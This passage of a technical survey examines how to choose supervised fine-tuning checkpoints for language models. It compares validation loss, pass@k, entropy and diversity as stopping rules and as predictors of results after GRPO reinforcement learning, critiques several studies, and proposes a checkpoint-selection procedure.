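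The theorem's bound is informative only when the training set is large compared with the range of models that training could produce. A model with billions of parameters can nearly memorise 12,000 solutions, so the bound would be far above 1 and would allow any loss of coverage. The paper's separate results on stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most training, assume a single pass over new examples and a much simpler model. Under those assumptions, ordinary gradient steps can give poor coverage of long answers, and limiting the size of the steps fixes this. None of these results predicts the epoch at which pass@k will peak.

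Cov_N also measures only whether the model can still write the source's answers. SFT data often has one solution per problem, so a model could cover the source perfectly while losing other correct methods that the base model could use. That loss would lower pass@k on problems where the source's method fails, but Cov_N would not change.

### Validation loss as a selector

Validation loss often reaches its minimum before pass@1 stops improving. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* recorded both for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In 10 of 11 runs, the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after the first epoch, while the best pass@1 on 3,000 development questions always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing checkpoints by loss would have lowered pass@1 by a median of 3.9 points.

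Part of that gap is due to chance. Each score uses one sample per question and has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the highest of several scores is probably an overestimate. Keeping the last checkpoint would also have worked well, as it was within 1.2 points of the best in every run.

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* avoids this bias by choosing checkpoints on one set of questions and testing them on another. It covers 60 runs on mathematics and 12 on commonsense questions, with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average difference in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with keeping the last checkpoint.

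| Rule | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Highest validation accuracy | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.15 | +0.12 |

The last rule can be used without knowing the correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives these answers most often. Only the losses in the first row are clearly different from zero. In a further test with 1,024 GSM8K validation questions, choosing by loss was also not clearly worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

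In the same work, the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of a test set beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half, so choosing and testing on the same questions overstates the gain. A developer who chooses by pass@k faces the same problem. All these scores come from one greedy answer per question, so they don't show whether the checkpoint with the lowest loss had better coverage.

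Validation loss was a better guide in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, where O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on four business tasks with various learning rates and batch sizes. For a given model, dataset and type of fine-tuning, runs with lower validation loss generally had higher judged quality. The rank correlations were between −0.38 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with higher quality. Loss was not a good guide for comparing model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but also lower quality scores.

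These runs all lasted one epoch, so they test whether loss can rank training settings, but not whether it can identify the right number of epochs. In a separate study of epochs, O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss got worse after about two epochs, while judged quality did not improve and general instruction following declined. Stopping near the lowest loss would therefore have sacrificed little on these tasks. One likely reason is that the training answers had been revised until they passed the same kind of evaluation that later scored the models, so imitating them closely was almost the same as doing the task well. In the Wikipedia task, however, an agent can reach the right answer through searches that look nothing like the demonstration, so a rising loss is a weaker guide to its success.

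A model can also score well on the training task while getting worse at others. Jin, Luan and colleagues report that performance on tasks unlike the training data peaked early in SFT and then declined, and that neither training loss nor test loss identified the best checkpoint.

### When the two rules agree

A rule that stops too early for pass@1 may stop at a good time for coverage. The linear classifier analyzed earlier shows why. It classifies 80 percent of test points correctly, and further training only makes it more confident.

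| Size of the weights | Validation loss | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 1.39 (lowest loss) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Validation loss is lowest when the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Beyond that point, confident mistakes raise the loss more than confident right answers lower it, and pass@8 falls for the same reason. Stopping at the lowest loss gives up 12 points of pass@1 but keeps nearly all the coverage.

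In Cobbe and colleagues' GPT-3 run, too, test loss began to rise early and coverage peaked early. In the Wikipedia study, the first-epoch checkpoints might also have had the best pass@k, but the researchers did not measure it.

The two rules give different stopping points when something other than overconfidence drives coverage. In the graph experiment, the model improved its average fit by neglecting a minority of problems, so the loss minimum came too late to preserve coverage. The minimum can also come too early if a model needs many passes to learn to finish its answers, as Olmo3-7B did in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments. If validation loss rises during those passes, a developer who stops at the minimum will miss most of the gain in pass@k. The developer can't tell from the loss curve alone whether the minimum is too early or too late.

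### Stopping at peak diversity

Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, stop SFT when the diversity of the model's answers peaks instead of when the evaluation score does. They track diversity with token entropy and self-BLEU, which is lower when sampled answers share fewer short word sequences. They report that this rule gives better results after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Their explanation is that the model drifts too far from the base model's distribution even before the usual signs of overfitting appear.

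Neither measure requires correct answers, so the rule is easier to apply than pass@k. But it can favour a checkpoint whose answers are varied but wrong. In Liu and colleagues' EvoLM-4B runs, entropy was highest at the under-trained checkpoint, while pass@k was highest at the moderately trained one, so a rule based on entropy alone would have stopped training too soon. Diversity is a more useful warning once the model writes complete answers with reasonable accuracy.

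Li and colleagues also built the idea into the training loss. Their Adaptive Early-Stop Loss balances learning new patterns against preserving the base model's distribution, both for single tokens and for longer stretches of text. According to BestHub's summary of the work, *Why the Best SFT Checkpoint May Hurt RL Performance*, the loss reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts confidently and relaxes training when the preceding text already fits well. In effect, training stops early on the parts the model has learned and continues on the rest. Similarly, one loss from the direct-answer experiments produces updates that fade once an answer is likely enough to appear among N samples.

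### What makes pass@k difficult to use

The most obvious drawback of measuring pass@k at every checkpoint is the amount of sampling. Testing 10 checkpoints on 500 problems with 64 answers per problem requires generating 320,000 answers. That is 320 million tokens at 1,000 tokens per answer, and 3.2 billion at 10,000, which is common for long reasoning. Measuring validation loss on 500 example answers at the same 10 checkpoints requires only 5,000 scorings, and a model can score all the tokens of an existing answer at once instead of generating them one by one.

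Small test sets make the results noisy. If pass@64 is 80 percent, its standard error is about 1.8 points with 500 problems and 7.3 points with 30 problems, the size of an AIME set. Comparing checkpoints on the same problems removes part of this error, because a hard problem tends to be hard for all of them. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also biases that score upward. If 10 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

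Drawing more than k answers per problem also reduces the noise. With exactly k answers, the standard estimate for each problem is either 0 or 1. For a problem with a success rate of 5 percent, the standard deviation of the pass@16 estimate is 0.50 with 16 answers and 0.21 with 64. A developer who draws 64 answers per problem therefore gets a less noisy comparison from pass@16 than from pass@64.

A smaller k can also select a different checkpoint, as it would have in the direct-answer experiment and in Aphale and Liu's Qwen runs. If GRPO comes next, the values of k should include the group size, to show how many groups would contain a right answer, and the temperature should match the one planned for GRPO. If the model will be deployed directly, k and the temperature should match the number of samples and the temperature that users will get.

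At very large k, pass@k also rewards guessing, as it probably did in the direct-answer AIME test. If a model narrows the answer down to 20 plausible numbers and picks among them at random, it has a 96 percent chance of giving the right one at least once in 64 attempts. Dragoi and colleagues (2025) propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the answers are correct. With τ = 0.1, the model in this example would get no credit, because only about 5 percent of its answers would be correct.

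Cover@τ has the opposite weakness. When τ is above 0.05, it ignores a problem that the model solves 5 percent of the time without guessing, though reinforcement learning may be able to build on such rare successes. For reinforcement learning with groups of eight, the silent-group threshold p*(8), or 0.083, would be a natural choice of τ. Using programming tasks with thorough unit tests, or checking the reasoning in a sample of correct answers, also limits the effect of guessing.

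### A procedure for choosing the checkpoint

These results suggest the following procedure for a model that will later be trained with GRPO using groups of eight. The procedure has not been tested as a whole.

1. Set aside two groups of about 500 problems similar to those planned for reinforcement learning, and keep both out of SFT. Use one to choose the checkpoint and the other to report its performance.
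2. Save about 10 checkpoints, more closely spaced in the first two epochs. Include the one with the lowest validation loss and the last one.
3. Draw 16 answers per problem from each checkpoint, with the temperature and length limit planned for reinforcement learning. Record pass@1, pass@8 and the share of answers that finish.
4. Drop checkpoints that often fail to finish or use the wrong format. From the rest, keep the three with the highest pass@8, plus the earliest one if it is within the margin of error.
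5. Draw 48 more answers per problem from these finalists and compute pass@16 and pass@32 from all 64. Check a sample of the rare successes for lucky guesses.
6. Keep the checkpoint with the highest pass@32. If the difference from an earlier checkpoint could be noise, keep the earlier one.
7. Measure the chosen checkpoint and the last one on the second group of problems.

With three finalists, steps 3 to 5 require 152,000 sampled answers, less than half of the 320,000 needed to sample 64 per problem from every checkpoint. The final test requires up to 64,000 more. A developer who plans no reinforcement learning and will use one answer per problem can skip most of these steps and keep the last checkpoint, unless another has clearly higher validation accuracy.

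The procedure assumes that the answer checker is reliable, that the held-out problems resemble the later training problems, and that a checkpoint's ability to find right answers matters more than other differences, such as how stable reinforcement learning will be. It also assumes that a finalist is good enough to use as saved. Most SFT runs lower the learning rate gradually, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run differs from the final checkpoint of a short one. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, with one demonstration per question, the third-epoch checkpoint scored 49.7 percent in a three-epoch run and 51.7 percent in a seven-epoch run. A developer who finds that epoch 3 is best should therefore keep that checkpoint, because a new run planned to end at epoch 3 would produce a different model that needs its own test.

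## Which measurements predict the result of reinforcement learning

Choosing an SFT checkpoint for reinforcement learning by its pass@k makes sense only if pass@k predicts the final model's performance. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning many models, running the same reinforcement learning on each, and comparing the final scores with measurements taken beforehand. In the largest such study, pass@64 predicted the final ranking of mathematics models much better than pass@1 did. In studies of code, logic puzzles and computer agents, pass@k sometimes barely differed between checkpoints or ranked them in the wrong order.

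### A million GPU hours on mathematics

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, using more than a million Nvidia A100 GPU-hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on mathematics solutions from the Llama-Nemotron dataset, then ran GRPO on the MATH training problems. For Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base, they used AceReasoner1.1 solutions for SFT and DeepScaleR problems for GRPO. A GRPO run took up to five days on eight GPUs. They measured the outcome as pass@1 after GRPO, averaged over seven benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC, AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench and Minerva.

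They considered two decisions a developer might face. In the first, the developer has a single SFT dataset and must decide how many examples to use and how many epochs to train for. In the second, the developer trains for one epoch and must decide whether to use the examples with the shortest solutions, those with the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

Before GRPO, they measured each model's pass@1, validation loss and pass@64, which they estimated from 256 answers per problem. They compared the predicted and actual rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For n models without ties, it is

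1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings.

| What varied | Model | pass@1 | Validation loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

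When models were trained for more epochs on the same data, pass@1 kept rising, but validation loss eventually rose too, and models with a higher loss gained less from GRPO. So validation loss can be useful before reinforcement learning, even though stopping SFT based on it often ends training too early for a model that will be deployed directly. A high loss can also mean that SFT was too short. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding models that have both a higher loss and a lower pass@1 than the others, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

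The last two rows omit validation loss because each dataset has its own held-out examples. Short, simple solutions are easier to predict than long ones, so a model trained on them can have a lower loss without being better prepared for reinforcement learning. pass@64 avoids this problem because every model answers the same questions.

### How firm these correlations are

Each correlation is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. With ten models, as in the second row, an approximate 95 percent interval is 0.29 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.78 and 0.69 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.92. These intervals overlap widely, although pass@64 predicted the result better than pass@1 in all four comparisons.

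A high rank correlation also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked model is the best one. If a ranking of ten models swaps first with second, third with fourth and so on, the correlation is still 0.94, but the developer picks the second-best model.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether these measurements could predict the final scores themselves. They fitted a straight line to some of the models, used it to predict the rest, and computed

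R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line does no better than guessing the average score for every model. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

| What varied | Model | pass@1 | Validation loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama | 0.57 ± 0.29 | 0.88 ± 0.09 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral | 0.29 ± 0.38 | 0.79 ± 0.26 | 0.57 ± 0.32 |
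| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.58 ± 0.20 | – | 0.92 ± 0.05 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.73 ± 0.16 | – | 0.98 ± 0.01 |

Kang and colleagues call the ± values standard errors, but these values are so large that they probably show the spread between splits. In the second row, the ranges for pass@1 and pass@64 overlap heavily. Ranking these Mistral models by pass@64 gave nearly the right order, but pass@64 predicted their scores only roughly. All the splits reuse the same few models, so the ± values don't show how much the result would change with different models.

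When only the choice of examples varied, a line fitted to three Llama models to predict the score after GRPO from pass@64 had an average R² of 0.89 on the other 14 models, compared with 0.40 for pass@1. A developer could therefore run GRPO on three candidates and use pass@64 to estimate the final scores of the rest.

Kang and colleagues leave Qwen3-4B-base out of the tables, saying that its final scores were close together whatever SFT it had received. But they also report that some SFT datasets clearly lowered its final score and others raised it, so there were differences to predict. The correlations therefore cover two models that SFT generally helped, but not the one it often harmed.

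Each final score is the best of several GRPO runs, so a measurement could rank models well in this study and still fail to identify a checkpoint from which most runs collapse.

### Token entropy on a coding model

Aphale and Liu compared predictors of peak pass@10 during GRPO, using SFT checkpoints of one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. They had 15 observations, from five SFT depths and three random seeds. They subtracted each seed's average before computing correlations, so that the correlations reflect differences between checkpoints.

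| Measurement before GRPO | Rank correlation with peak pass@10 |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | +0.69 |
| pass@64 | +0.57 |
| pass@10 | −0.54 |
| pass@1 | −0.75 |
| Expected reward variance | −0.75 |

The checkpoint with the highest pass@1 had the worst result after reinforcement learning. pass@64 correlated positively with the result, but it varied so little across the checkpoints that, with only 40 test problems, the differences could easily be noise.

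Entropy varied more, and it takes much less compute to measure than pass@64 because a single pass over each prompt is enough. But it did not rank the checkpoints much better. With the three seeds averaged first, entropy and pass@64 both have a rank correlation of 0.70 with the outcome.

Expected reward variance gave the wrong prediction, although it should be higher when GRPO has more to learn from. At success rates below one half, it rises with pass@1, so it was also highest for the deepest checkpoint.

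The number of SFT epochs would have predicted the result better than any measurement in the table, because the average peak pass@10 fell each time the number of epochs increased. Anything that changes steadily during SFT will correlate with the outcome in an experiment like this. Entropy may therefore have predicted the result only because it changed with the length of SFT.

The correlation with entropy across the five averages also depends on the outcome measure, dropping from 0.70 to 0.50 with the more precise pass@10 measured after training.

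Aphale and Liu argue that lower entropy should also lead to worse GRPO results in other models, even if the exact cutoffs differ. Their second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, does not support this. The checkpoint with the highest entropy had the lowest final pass@10, and the rank correlation between entropy and final pass@10 across the four averages is −0.80. Pass@10 before GRPO ranked all four correctly, although it had predicted the wrong direction for Qwen. However, the final scores differ by only 0.043, so there was little variation to predict.

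### An entropy threshold and a counterexample

Aphale and Liu turned the Qwen result into a rule that flags a checkpoint as high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats. They set this threshold after seeing the entropies of the same checkpoints, which ranged from 0.120 to 0.249 in one seed. In that seed, the rule flagged the checkpoints from 1.9, 2.9 and 5.8 epochs and passed the one from 3.8 epochs. But the 1.9-epoch checkpoint, which Aphale and Liu recommend, had the second-highest peak pass@10 on average, and the 3.8-epoch one had the second-lowest.

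For DeepSeek-Coder, none of the four checkpoints averaged below 0.18, and all of them improved under GRPO. The deepest checkpoint averaged 0.185, and the reported spread implies that at least one of its three seeds was below 0.18, but the checkpoint did about as well as the other three.

The threshold may not transfer to other models because Aphale and Liu measure entropy only where the answer begins. A model that opens every answer with the same phrase would have very low entropy there even if its solutions were varied. To find the right threshold for a new model, a developer would have to run GRPO from several checkpoints, which the rule is meant to avoid.

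They also propose monitoring entropy during GRPO and stopping a run if it falls by more than half between steps 10 and 150. This would save 62.5 percent of a failing run's compute. Entropy at step 10 correlated at +0.82 with peak pass@10, higher than any measurement taken before training. But the 3.8-epoch checkpoint also passed this test, as its entropy fell by only 28 percent in the seed used for calibration.

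Label smoothing is the clearest counterexample. The smoothed version of the deepest checkpoint had the highest pass@1 before GRPO, 0.600, and Aphale and Liu report that it also had the highest entropy in the study. A developer choosing by either measurement would have picked this model, but its peak pass@10 was the lowest, at 0.214. Raising entropy therefore does not necessarily make a model easier to train.

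Aphale and Liu reply that entropy is informative only when the uncertainty is among plausible continuations. In their formal version, one next token is right, with probability p, and the other tokens share the remaining probability in fixed proportions. If H_rest is the entropy among those other tokens, the total is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p)·H_rest.

This entropy rises with p as long as H_rest is below log((1 − p)/p), so higher entropy then means a higher success rate. But entropy mostly fell as pass@1 rose during the Qwen runs, so the argument doesn't explain why entropy predicted the outcome for the ordinary checkpoints either.

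### Damaged training data

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found almost no relation between scores before and after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions in 361 ways, planting errors such as wrong arithmetic or a missing step in 10 to 100 percent of the examples. They then ran the same GRPO on correct answers from each resulting model. The correlation between accuracy before and after GRPO was −0.063 for pass@1 and 0.000 for pass@32, and none of the values was statistically significant.

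Misra and colleagues' models scored so similarly after GRPO that there was very little difference to predict. On pass@2, the main measure, the model trained on clean data scored 43.6 percent after SFT, and the worst model scored close to zero. After GRPO, the clean-data model reached 60.7 percent and the worst model was only 1.8 points lower. A score near 60 percent on 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so most of the remaining differences could be noise. They also compared each pass@k only with the same pass@k after GRPO, so they didn't test whether pass@32 predicts final pass@1.

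Their results do show that a model with a low score after SFT can still have an ability that GRPO easily recovers. Accuracy before GRPO fell most when the training examples combined correct working with a wrong final answer. A model that has learned to imitate these examples can still reason correctly and only has to relearn the last step. pass@k would not detect this remaining ability either, because it measures only whether the final answer is correct.

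The outcome varied more when Misra and colleagues changed the kind of SFT. GRPO reached 35.0 percent without SFT. After SFT on just eight three-line additions with wrong answers, it reached 69.3 percent, well above the result after SFT on thousands of correct GSM8K solutions. They conclude that SFT mainly needs to teach the form of an answer. But eight additions with correct answers led to only 60.9 percent. It is hard to see why wrong sums would prepare a model better than correct ones, so results from single runs may vary by several points.

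### Different losses, similar scores

In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the SFT loss instead of the data. They compared 19 models on logic puzzles before and after identical reinforcement learning, and the ranking changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a loss that trains only on tokens the model already finds likely gave the best pass@1 before reinforcement learning and the worst afterwards. Ranking models by pass@k at large k did not always match the ranking after reinforcement learning either. They show this in a plot without correlations, so readers can't tell how often the rankings differed or compare the result directly with Kang's.

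Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversals to a mismatch: SFT examples come from another model, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers. Their remedy, PEAR, gives the token at position t a weight based on the rest of the example,

G_t ≈ Π_{j>t} p_model(y_j) / p_source(y_j),

where y_j is the j-th token. Training then puts less weight on steps that lead to a continuation the model would rarely write itself. After GRPO on mathematics, average pass@1 was 4 to 25 points higher with PEAR than with standard SFT across four models. Before GRPO, PEAR did not always have the higher score, so a developer choosing by that score could have rejected it.

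Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that work in a command-line terminal. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on recordings of another agent's work. They compared standard SFT, which trains only on the agent's commands and reasoning, with SFT that also trains the model to predict the terminal's output. The table shows both versions' scores on 89 terminal tasks before and after the same GRPO training.

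| Model | SFT trained on | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Actions | 4.5 → 5.6 | 16.9 → 18.0 |
| 4B | Actions and output | 4.4 → 7.2 | 18.0 → 19.1 |
| 8B | Actions | 9.2 → 12.3 | 24.7 → 23.6 |
| 8B | Actions and output | 7.9 → 11.0 | 22.5 → 27.0 |

At 4 billion parameters, the two models started with similar pass@k and entropy, but the one that had learned to predict the output gained more pass@1. At 8 billion, the model that had learned to predict the output started with lower pass@k and entropy than the other model but finished 3.4 points higher on pass@16. The standard errors are about 1.3 points and do not include variation between GRPO runs, so these differences are suggestive at most.

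Before GRPO, the models did clearly differ in how well they predicted the terminal's output. Training on actions alone made the model worse at this than the base model. For agents, the loss on text that the model never has to write might therefore be a useful predictor.

### How far the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much the models in each study differ in general ability. When some models are much better than others, many measurements will rank them correctly. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, gave them all the same kind of SFT and ran GRPO on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted pass@1 after GRPO well. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise reports that pretraining checkpoints with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k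 after reinforcement learning.

Pass@1 had a correlation of about +0.75 with the result of reinforcement learning in Kang and colleagues' study and −0.75 in Aphale and Liu's, possibly because their models differed for different reasons. Kang and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data, so some of their models were weak because they had seen too little. More data then improved scores both before and after GRPO. Aphale and Liu's checkpoints had all completed at least one epoch, and their pass@1 differed by less than four points. These checkpoints differed mostly in how often they had repeated the data, and more repetition raised pass@1 but harmed the later reinforcement learning.

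The sign for pass@64 is the same in both studies. The result on code may be weaker because of the test, since models that solve 90 percent of the problems within 64 attempts have little room to differ. A test with harder problems, and more than 40 of them, might have shown a larger difference in coverage.

The two studies also predict different outcomes, pass@1 for Kang and colleagues and the peak of pass@10 for Aphale and Liu. In the terminal study, the 8-billion-parameter model trained only on actions finished ahead on pass@1 and behind on pass@16, so no single measurement could have predicted the better model on both. This difference in outcomes can't fully explain the coding model, though, because the deepest checkpoint also collapsed on pass@1 in the seed that Aphale and Liu describe in detail.

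The reversals among SFT losses are harder to reconcile with Kang's results. All of Kang's models used the standard loss, and a new loss can change pass@64 and trainability in different ways. The high correlations therefore apply best to choosing between amounts of data or sets of examples under standard SFT in mathematics.

### From prediction to cause

A measured property can predict the result of reinforcement learning without causing it. Experiments that vary the SFT data give better evidence of causation, and Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) ran one in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They selected two equally large sets of solutions from one pool of verified solutions, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar sequences. They used the same SFT and GRPO recipes for both.

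On logic puzzles from environments absent from SFT, OLMo3-7B's pass@8 after GRPO was 16.9 points higher with the varied solutions than with the deliberately uniform ones. The varied set still led by 3.4 to 6.2 points on average over ten mathematics benchmarks when a single model wrote every solution, so the benefit did not depend on mixing solutions from several stronger models. However, a deliberately uniform set is a weak baseline. Compared with random selection and four other selection methods, choosing varied solutions raised the average score by a relative 1.2 to 10.8 percent.

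The researchers also measured the share of problems on which eight attempts included both right and wrong answers, since only these groups of attempts provide a training signal. Unlike pass@8, this measure excludes problems the model solves on every attempt. For OLMo3-7B on 64 mathematics problems, the share was 54.7 percent after SFT on varied solutions and 46.9 percent after SFT on similar ones, although the first model had slightly lower accuracy.

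That difference is five problems, so it is weak evidence by itself. Before GRPO, the puzzle models showed the same pattern on a separate set of questions. Zhang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that varied SFT data improves the final model, but only suggestive evidence that a larger share of mixed groups is the reason. They could test this explanation by choosing GRPO problems separately for each model so that both start with the same share of mixed groups. If the model trained on varied solutions still improved more, something else about its SFT would have to be the cause.
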